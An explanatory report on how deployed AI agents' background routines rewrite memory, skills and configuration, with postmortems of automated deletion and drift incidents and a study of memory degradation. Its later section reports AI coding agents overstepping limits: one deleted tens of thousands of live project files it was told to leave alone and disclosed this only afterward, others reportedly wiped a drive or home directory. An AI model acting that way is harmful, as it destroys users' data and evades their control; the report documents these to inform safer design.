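# Governing the unsupervised self-maintenance of deployed AI agents

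## What a self-maintenance routine is and what it changes

AI agents that run for weeks or months accumulate notes about their users, saved procedures, settings and records of old conversations. Self-maintenance routines are background jobs that tidy this material. They rewrite memory, shorten history, archive unused procedures and repair configuration files, often at night and often with nobody watching. Agents read the same material when they start their next task, so tidying it can change what they do.

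OpenClaw is open-source software that lets people run an AI agent on their own machine and talk to it over chat apps. Under the default settings in *Dreaming*, the manual page for its memory routine, the nightly process goes roughly as follows. At 3 a.m. a scheduler starts a job that reads recent daily notes, a record of which memories the agent has looked up lately, and transcripts of recent conversations. The job removes duplicates, sets candidate lines aside and writes short reflections on recurring themes. It then scores the candidates, and a language model picks which ones to add to a file called MEMORY.md and which older entries to merge or replace. The program saves the old file, writes the new version in its place and puts a summary in another file, DREAMS.md, but doesn't send a chat message. In the morning the agent starts work with a slightly different account of its owner, who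 can learn about the change by opening DREAMS.md or a tab in the control panel.

### What counts as a routine

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and can act over many steps without a person directing each one. A harness, such as OpenClaw, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, context and schedule. Agent state is everything that persists and shapes later behaviour: memory, instructions, configuration, credentials, scheduled jobs, working files and skills. Skills are stored procedures that the agent can load and follow in later tasks. A self-maintenance routine is a recurring or automatically triggered process by which an agent or its harness changes the agent's state without changing the model's weights.

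Work that the user asked for falls outside this definition, even when it changes the same files. If a developer tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to always use a particular package manager, saving a note about it is the requested task. The border is blurry because Claude Code also saves notes that nobody requested, and displays a line such as "Saved 2 memories" when it does. These automatic saves fit the definition of a routine, though the user is probably at least present when they happen.

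A vendor's model update can alter the behaviour of many agents without changing any of their state files, and it comes with a changelog entry. On 9 November 2026, for example, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 the default Fable model in Claude Code. A memory rewrite, by contrast, affects one agent, and its content may be something no other person has seen. The two also interact. Hermes Agent, a harness from the AI company Nous Research, runs the model-driven part of its housekeeping on the user's main chat model unless the user picks another, so switching the chat model also changes which model does the housekeeping.

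### Why agents need upkeep

Agents write notes as they work, and each note reflects one session. *Dreams*, Anthropic's documentation for a memory-cleaning service, says that over many sessions a memory store fills up with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. Length is also a problem because an agent may not load all of its memory. Claude Code, for example, starts a conversation by loading only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever comes first. An entry below the cutoff has no effect unless the agent opens the file and reads further.

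Skills pile up in much the same way. Hermes saves a skill each time the agent solves a new problem, and Nous Research's *Curator* warns that without maintenance a user ends up with dozens of narrow near-duplicates. These use tokens, the units of text that models process and vendors bill for, and can crowd out useful skills. Anthropic's *settings reference* says that Claude Code reserves 1% of the context window (the text a model can take in at once) for the list of skills. When the list exceeds that share, the program drops the descriptions of the least-used skills, and the model becomes less likely to choose them.

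A long conversation can outgrow the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter summary. Claude Code does this automatically by default. It also compacts some conversations that the user has left idle, by default once they have reached 200,000 tokens and about an hour has passed since the last request. It does so largely to reduce cost, because the stored copy of the conversation that makes requests cheaper is about to expire. The user sees a notice on returning. Compaction can lose a rule that the user gave only in conversation.

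There is some evidence that upkeep improves performance. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that agents at Harvey, which makes legal software, completed tasks about six times as often in tests once they had the memory-cleaning service. Their starting completion rate was therefore at most about 17%, so they had been failing most of the tasks. The result doesn't show how much upkeep helps an agent that already succeeds most of the time.

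### Memory: rewriting in place, or on a copy

Memory consolidation means rewriting stored memories by merging, correcting, generalising or removing entries. Claude Code has a background routine for it, and most of the public detail comes from outsiders who read the program's code. The blog post *How Claude Dreams* describes three checks, cheapest first. At least 24 hours must have passed since the last run. At least five sessions must have touched the project since then. And no other copy of Claude Code may be consolidating the same project, which the program checks with a lock file. If all three hold, the harness starts a second agent in the background with a prompt in four phases:

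1. It lists the memory directory, reads the index and skims the existing files.
2. It gathers new information, from daily logs first, then from memories that no longer match the code, and last from session transcripts, which it searches for particular terms and does not read through.
3. It merges related memories, corrects stale facts and turns phrases like "last week" into dates.
4. It prunes the index to under 200 lines and about 25 kilobytes, and resolves contradictions.

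The background agent can read any file but can edit only those in the memory directory. It has no command for deleting a file, although it can empty one by overwriting it. Its edits are made directly to the live files.

According to the post, the operation is idempotent, meaning that running it again does no further harm, so the next pass will look at the same files and can fix a bad merge. This seems too optimistic, because the next pass starts from the rewritten files. A detail that the last pass dropped survives only in the logs and transcripts, and the prompt treats transcripts as a last resort. Claude Code also deletes old transcripts after a retention period, but not memory files, so an error can remain in memory after the evidence needed to correct it is gone. Separate experiments on agents suggest that consolidation can damage memory.

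Users see little of this. coder-rocks.pages.dev's *Dream*, another reading of the code, mentions a quiet "Improved N memories" message, and *How Claude Dreams* also mentions an entry in the list of background tasks. It is also hard to know who has the routine. Tessl, a software company, reported in March 2026 that it was not yet an official feature. The post *Does Claude Code Need Sleep* traced it to a switch on Anthropic's servers that was off by default. Users could see the switch in a menu but could not turn it on. The memory section of Anthropic's settings reference has keys for compaction and automatic notes, both on by default, but none for consolidation.

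OpenClaw's routine does a similar job with more machinery around the model. A candidate memory must clear thresholds for its overall score, for how often the agent has recalled it and for how many different queries brought it up. The score is a weighted sum:

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Relevance when retrieved | 0.30 |
| Frequency | 0.24 |
| Variety of queries | 0.15 |
| Recency | 0.15 |
| Recurrence over several days | 0.10 |
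| Density of concepts | 0.06 |

Activity in the two earlier phases of the night adds a small boost. The program then removes candidates whose recorded origin is untrusted before passing the rest to the model. The model returns decisions to add, merge or replace entries, but writes no memory text. Ordinary code applies the decisions, using the wording of the source notes. The program rejects a rewrite that loses more than 25% of the earlier entries, omits a source reference for a promoted entry, or exceeds the file's size budget. It then adds the new entries at the end of the file instead.

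These checks are sensible, but the loss limit applies to each run separately. If a nightly job removed as much as the limit allows every time, always starting with the oldest material, at most 0.75⁷ of the original entries, about 13%, would remain after a week, and every run would have passed. Nothing suggests that this happens in practice, but the limit protects much better against a large loss in one night than against a slow one.

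The defaults have also changed. An older copy of the OpenClaw manual described the routine as opt-in and as only appending to MEMORY.md. The routine is now on by default, and it merges and replaces content. OpenAI has so far been more cautious with its coding agent Codex. OpenAI's *Memories* describes background memory-writing that waits for a conversation to go idle and stays off until the user enables it.

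Anthropic's Dreams service, for developers who build agents on its platform, works differently. A developer's program submits a job that names one existing memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions. The job takes minutes to a few hours and produces a second store, with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced by the latest value, without modifying the original. When the job finishes, the developer can inspect the new store, attach it to future sessions or delete it. If the job fails partway, the developer can still inspect the partial output, and the agent keeps using its old memory.

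So a bad rewrite has no effect until a person or program attaches it. Anthropic lets developers either review changes before they take effect or have the process update memory automatically. A few lines of code that attach each new store as soon as the job completes would take the person out of the process, though the copy would still be kept.

### Skills: archiving and patching

The Hermes curator starts when at least seven days have passed since its last run and the agent has been idle for at least two hours. On a new installation, it waits seven days before its first real pass, which gives the user time to look around or switch it off.

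The curator's standard pass uses no language model. It marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and moves the skill's folder to an archive after 30 days. A user can restore the folder with one command. Further down, the same manual page still gives these periods as 30 and 90 days, so a user who relied on that passage would expect a skill to stay out of the archive two months longer than it does. The curator skips skills that the user has pinned or that any scheduled job refers to. In a second pass, a model merges overlapping skills into broader ones. This pass is off by default because it uses tokens and makes broad structural changes. The curator takes a snapshot of the whole skill library before the second pass, and it writes a report to a log folder for every run.

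By default, the curator handles only skills marked as open to automatic curation. Skills that the user wrote, or asked for in conversation, don't carry this marker, so the curator doesn't archive them. But Hermes also runs a separate background review about every ten turns of the agent, and this review can patch or rewrite any skill it learns from, including handwritten and pinned ones. A user who wants to approve those edits first has to turn on a setting. The harness records each edit in a ledger together with the earlier text, but if writing the ledger entry fails, the edit still goes through.

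### Configuration: which repairs ask first

Settings go stale when a new version renames an option, a plugin disappears or a login expires. OpenClaw's *Doctor* describes the command `openclaw doctor` as a tool for repairing and migrating an installation. Running the command is ordinary maintenance when a person types it and reads the output, but it becomes a self-maintenance routine when a software update, a script or the agent itself runs it.

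How much it asks depends on the mode, as OpenClaw's *Run doctor* sets out:

- Plain `doctor` asks before making repairs. "Safe migrations", which convert settings to the current format and move stored files to their current locations, go ahead regardless.
- `--yes` accepts the default repairs without asking.
- `--fix` applies the recommended repairs, with a few exceptions that still need a person.
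- `--non-interactive` asks nothing and, used alone, makes only safe migrations. It skips restarts and other actions that need confirmation.
- `--lint` reports problems and changes nothing.

When OpenClaw's System agent runs the tool, the tool behaves as it does with `--non-interactive`, so the agent can only repair itself through migrations. The `--fix` mode makes broader repairs. According to OpenClaw's *Other checks and repairs*, it deletes settings the program doesn't recognise and lists each one, removes entries for plugins it can't find, and deletes a custom order of login credentials if every login on the list is gone and other usable ones exist. The program keeps rotating backups of the configuration file.

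Archiving an orphaned conversation transcript, by contrast, always requires a person to confirm. Yet `--fix` can remove entries from the user's list of forbidden plugins. That seems a more serious change than renaming an old transcript, because the prohibition is presumably gone if someone later reinstalls the plugin.

| Routine | Trigger | State written | In place or on a copy | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
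| Claude Code consolidation | 24 hours and five sessions since the last run | Memory files and their index | In place | The user, by a brief message and an entry in the task list |
| Claude Code idle compaction | About an hour idle, 200,000 tokens or more | Conversation history | In place | The user, by a notice afterwards |
| Anthropic Dreams | A call from a developer's program | A new memory store | Copy | The developer, if the program checks the job |
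| Hermes curator, standard pass | Seven days since the last run and two hours idle | Location and status of skills | Moves the original to an archive | Anyone who opens the run report |
| Hermes background review | About every ten turns | Text of any skill | In place, earlier text in a ledger | Anyone who opens the ledger |
| OpenClaw dreaming | 3 a.m. every day | MEMORY.md | In place, earlier file saved | Anyone who opens DREAMS.md or the Dreams tab |
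| OpenClaw doctor, non-interactive | The System agent or a script | Configuration and stored files | In place, with backups of the configuration | Whoever or whatever started it |

### Three senses of "unsupervised"

People call all of these routines unsupervised, but the word can mean that nobody starts the run, nobody approves the change, or nobody reads the result.

A routine can be unsupervised in one of these ways and supervised in the others. A person who types `openclaw doctor --fix` starts the run and will probably read the list of repairs, but does not approve the repairs individually. A developer can schedule Anthropic's Dreams to run every night, so that nobody starts it, and still compare the new store with the old one each morning before attaching it. Nobody has to start OpenClaw's nightly routine or approve its changes, but it writes a summary that its owner may read every day.

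The least worrying of the three is that nobody starts the run. Most of the world's computers run backups this way, and people accept it. Approval and reading can partly substitute for each other. If a person looks at the result the next day and can still restore the old state, a missing approval means perhaps a day of odd behaviour. When both are missing, an error stays until the agent does something strange enough for someone to investigate, and by then several later runs may have built on it.

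Documentation can specify who starts a run and who approves it, but it can't ensure that anyone reads the result. A single agent that writes a nightly summary produces up to 365 a year, nearly all of them dull, and most owners would probably stop opening them within a few months.

### Names for the controls

Software engineers' terms for the ways of catching a bad change also work for agents. In a review, a person judges a proposed change before it takes lasting effect. An admission test, such as OpenClaw's 25% limit, is an automated check that a proposed change must pass before the system keeps it. A rollback restores an earlier recorded state after a change.

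Drift is the accumulated difference between the state a system should be in and the state it is in. A postmortem is an account of an incident, its causes and the repairs, usually written by the operator, that helps people learn from what went wrong.

Staged rollout means exposing a change to a small share of machines, users or tasks first, and expanding it only if measurements stay good. Anthropic's server-side switch would allow a staged rollout of Claude Code's consolidation feature. Once the feature is on, however, each rewrite of an agent's memory file takes effect for that agent all at once, not in stages.

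## Routines that delete what they judge unused

Deletion is the hardest kind of maintenance to undo because it may leave nothing to work from, whereas a badly merged memory still leaves some text.

A routine that deletes items it classifies as unused is safe only if its list of candidates is correct, its test for whether an item is in use is correct, and nothing changes between the test and the deletion. Operators of large computer services have automated this kind of cleanup, and some have published detailed accounts of how it went wrong. Those accounts don't involve language models, but an agent's cleanup depends on the same conditions, and its failures are much less well documented.

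### A plan that went live as cleanup deleted it

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, runs a database service called DynamoDB. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into the numeric IP addresses of machines. AWS constantly updates DynamoDB's DNS records as it adds machines and others fail. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan for each endpoint (a name at which programs reach the service), listing which machines should receive traffic and how much. Three programs called Enactors apply the plans, running independently in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails. After applying a plan, an Enactor deletes plans that are much older.

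On the night of 19 October 2025, two Enactors got in each other's way. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) sets out the sequence, with A and B here standing for the two Enactors:

1. Enactor A picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and started applying it to one endpoint after another. It ran into unusual delays and had to retry several endpoints.
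2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Enactor B picked up one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
4. Enactor B started its cleanup. At the same moment Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Enactor A had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the answer was now out of date.
5. Enactor B's cleanup deleted Enactor A's plan for being many generations old. That plan was now live, so every IP address for the endpoint disappeared.

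The automation could not repair this because the missing plan left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying later plans. An Enactor replaces the current plan with a new one, so presumably it could not proceed without a current plan. Engineers traced the problem to DNS after 50 minutes and restored the records themselves at 2:25 a.m. Connections recovered by 2:40, just under three hours after the problem began.

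The cleanup had removed only one outdated list of addresses, but the whole event ran for about fourteen and a half hours. The system that launches new virtual servers had fallen too far behind to catch up by itself, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. *AWS Outage* (2025), from heise online, lists Amazon's video and music streaming and the messaging app Signal among the affected services.

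This is a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous processes acts first. The test of use was also weak. The cleanup treated old plans as unused, which they almost always are. Checking whether any endpoint was using the plan would have been better. Even then, an endpoint could start using the plan after the check, unless the check and the deletion happened as a single step that no other process could interrupt.

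AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It said that before switching them back on, it would fix the race condition and add protections against applying incorrect plans.

Agents' routines can overlap in the same way. Outsiders describe a lock file on Claude Code's memory consolidation, but it isn't clear from their descriptions that the lock stops an ordinary session from saving a note while consolidation is running. The consolidation could then overwrite that note with a version it prepared a minute earlier.

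### Healthy machines that failed the test

A clearer case of a bad test came later that morning. AWS's Network Load Balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, has a subsystem that checks servers and takes unhealthy ones out of service. It began bringing new servers into service before their network settings had fully reached them. Some healthy servers failed a check and then passed the next one, so they kept dropping out of DNS and coming back. The extra work overloaded the subsystem, which triggered automatic failovers that removed more capacity. Engineers disabled the automatic failovers at 9:36 a.m., and all the available healthy servers returned to service. The repair was easy because the subsystem had only taken the servers out of service. AWS has since promised a "velocity control", a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger a failover.

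The tests that agents' software uses to judge whether something is unused seem no stronger. OpenClaw's repair tool might treat a plugin on a disconnected drive as uninstalled and remove its settings. A saved procedure for annual accounts can sit idle for eleven months and then be essential, which is a good reason for the Hermes curator to archive idle skills rather than delete them.

### A query that returned everything

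Cloudflare carries internet traffic for other companies. Some customers bring their own blocks of IP addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. If the announcement stops, nobody can reach them.

Cloudflare used to remove prefixes manually when customers requested it. It considered manual changes so close to live systems risky, and Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that the task behind the outage was meant to replace a dangerous manual step. The new task regularly queried an internal database service for prefixes awaiting deletion and deleted them.

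*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) traces the fault to the task's query, which sent the filter `pending_delete` without a value. The server applied the filter only if the value was not empty, so it skipped the filter and returned every customer prefix. The task queued the whole list and worked through it, deleting each prefix and the settings attached to it.

The task started at 17:56 UTC on 20 February 2026. Seventeen minutes later, engineers began investigating failures on one of Cloudflare's own websites, and at 18:46 one of the engineers stopped the task. By then it had removed about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes. At that pace it would have removed the rest in under two and a half more hours.

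Most affected customers had lost only the announcement and could restore it themselves from Cloudflare's dashboard. For about 300 prefixes, the task had also deleted the settings that tie a prefix to a Cloudflare product. Customers could not restore these from the dashboard, so engineers had to send a new configuration to every machine at the edge of the network. Laravel could not use the dashboard, and its hosting service was down for about three and a quarter hours (Laravel, 2026). Cloudflare finished the repair at 23:03. It gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its timeline covers an hour less.

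The faulty code had been in Cloudflare's code base for 15 days before release. Reviewers and testers had concentrated on the steps a customer would take to remove a prefix, and those worked. According to Tuber and Trumic, no test covered the task changing customer data without an explicit request. Developers of agents could easily leave the same gap, since it is natural to test what happens when a user asks for something.

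Cloudflare promised a stricter format for such queries. It also plans to apply changes from saved snapshots, so it can return customers to a working version almost immediately. In addition, it plans to build a circuit breaker that stops changes when prefixes disappear too fast or too broadly.

### The right script with the wrong identifiers

People launched the deletion at Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, so it was neither self-maintenance nor unsupervised. It is relevant because the people involved checked the script but not the list they gave it.

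Atlassian wanted to remove an old add-on, Insight, from customers' sites. A site holds all of a customer's Atlassian products, users and settings. The team that requested the work was supposed to supply the add-ons' identifiers but supplied the identifiers of whole sites. The deletion interface accepted both kinds and deleted whatever the identifier referred to, add-on or whole site, without a warning.

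Atlassian (2022) describes three checks that the job passed. Peer reviewers checked which interface the script called and how, but not what the identifiers referred to. A run in the test environment could not reveal the mistake because those identifiers did not exist there. A first live run on 30 sites succeeded because its identifiers dated from before the misunderstanding. The next run, on 5 April 2022, deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes.

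Atlassian's monitoring did not detect the deletions because the sites had gone through a standard deletion workflow. A customer filed a support ticket eight minutes after the script started, but Atlassian did not open a major incident until 08:17 UTC, 16 minutes after the script had finished. Many other customers could not file a ticket because the form required a valid site address, and the script had deleted those addresses along with the administrators' contact details.

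Atlassian had backups and says that customers lost at most five minutes of data. Restoring the sites was difficult because the company knew how to bring back one site, but had no process for restoring hundreds into databases that other customers were still using. Its first method took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch. A later, faster method reused the old identifiers and took about 12 hours per site. The last customers got their sites back on 18 April, nearly two weeks after losing them.

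TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022) quotes the company's explanation that the script could either mark data for deletion, the everyday setting, or delete it permanently when compliance rules require that. Staff mistakenly ran it in the permanent mode, and with the wrong list.

Atlassian immediately blocked bulk site deletions. It also promised to delete customer data permanently only after a stage in which it could be recovered, to introduce such deletions gradually, and to test restoration beforehand. In August 2022, it reported that it had reduced the number of services able to make these deletions. In November 2022, it announced that it would suspend a site for 14 days and notify its administrators before deleting it automatically.

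### A cleanup that followed links out of its folder

In the best-known recent case involving an agent, a developer wrote on Reddit in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds.

The developer had asked for eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent was to work on copies and leave the original alone, and the first ten repairs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) adds that an existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

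The mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads somewhere else on the disk, and these led into the live project. The script followed them and deleted what it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were in the mirror. The agent told the developer that it had broken something only after the script had finished.

The deleted files included most of the project's Git repository, the local record of its earlier versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer admitted having no current copy on a remote server.

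In a loose sense, the agent was clearing working files, because the mirror was a disposable copy that existed for its repairs. But the user had asked for the rebuild and nothing ran on a schedule, so this was a requested task, not a self-maintenance routine. The agent itself chose how to do the deletion.

All of this rests on one person's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* has "allegedly" in its headline. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* omits that qualifier but only summarises TechRadar. Antipov states that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The mechanism is at least plausible, since deletion scripts that follow links are an old problem.

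The remedies offered were advice to users to keep a separate backup and to check deletion commands before they run. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files its commands can reach, but on Windows it works only with an added Linux layer.

Other users describe similar accidents. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports losing about 240 GB after moving the standard Windows folders to a second drive. According to another post in the thread, an agent asked to delete unnecessary files from a project folder began deleting files across the whole C: drive. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes the incident closest to self-maintenance, in which an agent mistook the user's home directory for its own temporary backup and deleted it. These are also individual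 reports, so they don't show how often such accidents happen.

### Safer ways to delete

In all four main cases, the deletion destroyed something the repair needed. AWS's automation needed a live plan to replace, Cloudflare's dashboard needed the product settings, Atlassian's support staff needed customers' contact details, and the developer needed the Git history. A routine that prunes an agent's files should therefore have no write access to the storage that holds earlier versions, because otherwise one mistake can delete both a file and its backup.

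Four designs reduce the damage in different ways. The judgements in the table are inferences from the published accounts.

| Case | Mark first, delete later | Archive instead | Cap on deletions per run | Refuse an empty or unbounded selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Probably prevents the outage | Faster repair at best | No effect, one deletion was enough | No effect |
| Cloudflare | Easier repair | Easier repair | Limits the outage to the cap | Prevents it |
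| Atlassian | Repair in hours, perhaps, not days | Same | Helps only if it counts sites separately from add-ons | No effect |
| 48,000 files | Prevents it, if marking doesn't touch linked files | Prevents it, if the script renames the top folder | Limits the loss | Prevents it only if the check follows links |

Marking something for deletion and waiting before deleting it would probably have prevented the AWS outage. The old plan would have stayed live briefly, until the next Enactor replaced it. In other cases, waiting helps only if someone notices the mistake before the deletion. Atlassian's version makes this likely because it suspends the site first, and users who lose access will complain within minutes. If something is marked silently and keeps working, nobody will notice the mistake until it is deleted. Even suspension gives little warning for things that are rarely used. Nobody would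 miss the annual-accounts procedure during a 14-day wait in June, for example, so the waiting period should be longer than the normal gap between uses.

**Routines can archive files instead of deleting them.** An archive sets no deadline for restoring files, so it suits rarely used ones better than deletion does. The outcome still depends on how the routine moves the files. If the agent had renamed the mirror's top folder, the junctions would have moved with it and the live project would have stayed where it was. A script that followed links and moved the contents one file at a time would have emptied the live project into the archive, which would have been disruptive but recoverable.

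Operators should cap how much a routine can delete, as AWS's velocity control and Cloudflare's circuit breaker do. The limit can be set a little above the largest normal run on record. A routine that reaches it has to stop and alert someone rather than resume at its next run. If Cloudflare's task had deleted 50 prefixes per run and continued an hour later, it would have removed all of them in under four days.

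The speed of deletion matters as well as the number of items deleted. Atlassian's script deleted about 38 sites a minute, and staff linked the support ticket to the script 75 minutes after the run began. If the script had deleted one site a minute, they could have stopped it after about 75 sites. The whole job would have taken almost 15 hours at that rate, which seems acceptable for removing an obsolete add-on.

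**A routine can refuse an empty or unbounded selector**, which is the query, list, folder path or other input that tells it which items to act on. This is the easiest of the designs to implement, and rejecting a filter without a value would have stopped Cloudflare's task before its first deletion. It doesn't catch a selector that is specific but wrong, as Atlassian's list was. The fix there is to make the caller state what type of item it wants to delete, so that a request to delete an add-on fails when the identifier belongs to a site. The coding agent's script would have had to work out where each file actually was and refuse to delete anything outside the mirror.

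A routine can also check, immediately before each deletion, that the item still qualifies. Cloudflare's task could have checked whether each prefix was really awaiting deletion, which would have shown that nearly all of them were not.

### What keeping everything costs

Saving storage is a poor reason to delete most of an agent's state. A nightly copy of the 25 kilobytes that Claude Code loads from its memory index would take up about 9 megabytes a year, roughly the size of two phone photos. Transcripts take more room, and full copies of a project can take far more, so it makes sense to limit those.

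Privacy is a stronger reason to delete data permanently. Agents' memories hold facts about their owners and other people, some of whom may have a legal right to have those facts erased. An archive that nobody ever empties would defeat that right. Atlassian needed a permanent deletion mode for this reason, but it did not have to put that mode in the same script as the everyday one. A separate tool that few people or programs can run would meet the legal need with less risk. Keeping old configuration files is also risky, because they may contain passwords that still work.

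Old material can also come back into use. AWS's outage began when a slow process applied an outdated plan, and an agent that searches its own archive could likewise find a superseded instruction and follow it. The archive therefore has to be kept outside whatever the agent loads or searches in normal work, and restoring anything from it has to require a person or a separate command.

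## Drift in configuration and in agent memory

State can also go wrong when nobody deletes anything. A machine can miss an update that others received, or an agent can rewrite its notes so often that they no longer match what happened. Engineers call the first problem configuration drift and have long experience with it. It is less obvious what "drift" should mean for an agent's memory.

### Measuring drift

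Measuring drift requires something to compare against. For configuration, this is usually a baseline. *Baseline configuration*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on, and that can change only through change control. Drift at a given moment is the list of items on which the actual configuration differs from the baseline.

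An approved change alters the baseline and the machine together, so it leaves no drift. A change to the machine alone counts as drift, even if it was a good idea. A fault is an event, such as a crash, and a server that restarts with the same settings afterward has not drifted. A failed update leaves drift that remains until someone repairs it, and later failures can add to it.

Red Hat's *Managing Configuration Drift*, from the manual for a server-monitoring product, presents a choice between comparing a file with an established baseline and comparing it with the version immediately before it. The choice matters most for slow changes, because each step can pass a comparison with the previous version while the total loss keeps growing, as with OpenClaw's 25% limit.

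### A server that kept the old code

Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, traces the loss to one of eight servers.

The servers ran a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders even when the customer's order had been filled.

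In July 2012 Knight prepared the program for a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reuse its flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, so the same flag now had different effects on different servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

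When the scheme began on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Staff tried to fix the problem by uninstalling the new code from the seven working servers. All eight servers then ran the same old code, and more orders set off Power Peg.

An internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that either a simple double-check of the installation or monitoring that included the emails could have prevented the losses. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

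Comparing code versions across the eight servers would have revealed the missing update in the days before it did harm. It would not have revealed the broken counter, because every server had the same defect and Knight had accepted that configuration. Drift checks find only departures from the reference, so they miss defects in the reference itself.

### A deliberate change that Puppet undid

Many tools, including Flux, correct drift as well as detect it. Flux's *Core Concepts* calls this reconciliation, which means making the running system match a declared desired state. Such a tool would probably have copied the new code to Knight's eighth server, but one also caused the outage at Reddit.

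Reddit used an autoscaler to start and shut down servers as traffic rose and fell. Each server registered with ZooKeeper, a coordination service, to show that it was running. In August 2016, engineers began moving to a new ZooKeeper cluster. They stopped the autoscaler so that it wouldn't interfere, then started pointing servers at the new cluster.

A Reddit engineer described what followed in a 2017 talk published by InfoQ. About a third of the way through the move, Puppet, a tool that keeps servers in line with a declared configuration, restarted the autoscaler during its half-hourly run. The autoscaler was still reading the old cluster, where the migrated servers no longer appeared, so it treated them as unhealthy and shut down about a third of Reddit's servers.

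Replacements started automatically, but the new cache servers were empty, and the databases behind them couldn't handle the extra traffic. The Register (2016) reported that the site went down for over an hour on 11 August and took three hours to return to normal. (It also reported that the tool had restarted ZooKeeper, but in the engineer's more detailed account it was the autoscaler.)

Puppet worked as designed. The engineers had stopped the autoscaler on the server without updating the declaration, so Puppet treated the change as drift. They could have updated the declaration or paused Puppet first. The engineer also suggested putting an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script, which would have made the restart harmless. Reddit began building a new autoscaler that would not act on large numbers of servers at once.

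Reporting the difference to someone who would act on it would have been better than leaving it uncorrected, as at Knight, or making an unwanted correction, as at Reddit. Knight had emails about the difference, but nobody acted on them. Automatic correction makes more sense where people change the system only by changing its declared state. OpenGitOps, a set of standards for managing systems this way, requires a declared desired state with a complete version history.

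Agents' repair tools can undo deliberate changes, as happened at Reddit. OpenClaw's doctor deletes unrecognised settings, but the user may have added one on purpose for a plugin that isn't installed yet.

### Memory has no declared correct state

An earlier version of a memory file is a poor baseline because the file is supposed to change, and nobody writes down in advance what it should contain. Comparing versions measures how much has changed but not whether the changes are right. For example, if the user moves from Leeds to Lisbon, an entry for their home city that still matches last month's version is wrong.

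One way to detect drift in an agent's memory is to give the agent the same questions or tasks at intervals and check whether its score falls. Another is to compare what its memory says about what happened or what works with the evidence in the raw records, which are transcripts, logs and the results of earlier tasks. Drift can then be defined as the accumulated difference between the statements in memory and what the records support. This definition covers invented facts, outdated facts and rules stored without the conditions they once had. It doesn't settle which facts belong in memory, since leaving out trivia is a large part of memory's purpose.

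Checking the memory file alone may not be enough, because an agent's changed behaviour can persist after someone restores its instruction file. Still, the two references make it possible to study the effects of consolidation. Two studies from 2026 did this, and their results look contradictory.

### Useful memories that got worse

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that turn their experience into written lessons. The main test uses puzzles in which the model sees examples of a coloured grid before and after a change and has to write a program that makes the same change. The puzzles come from six families with different rules, such as keeping only the largest object or only the objects inside a frame. In the central experiments the researchers supplied correct solutions, so mistakes in the solutions could not explain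 faults in the memory.

In one test, GPT-5.4 solved 19 puzzles without any memory. It then went through those puzzles and their solutions one at a time, updating its lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%). (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the figure and the body of the paper show accuracy falling to roughly that level.) When the model consolidated all 19 solutions in a single update, accuracy stayed at or near 100%.

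After one such ten-round run, the memory had shrunk to a single entry about finding a frame, keeping the objects inside it and hollowing them out. Given a puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour, the model followed the entry and produced an empty grid. Without memory, it solved the same puzzle in eight lines of code.

The starting score of 100% exaggerates the fall, because a set of puzzles that a model has just solved will include some lucky successes. When the researchers repeated the test ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% after a single consolidation and 55.8% after one-at-a-time updates, a much smaller gap than in the original test.

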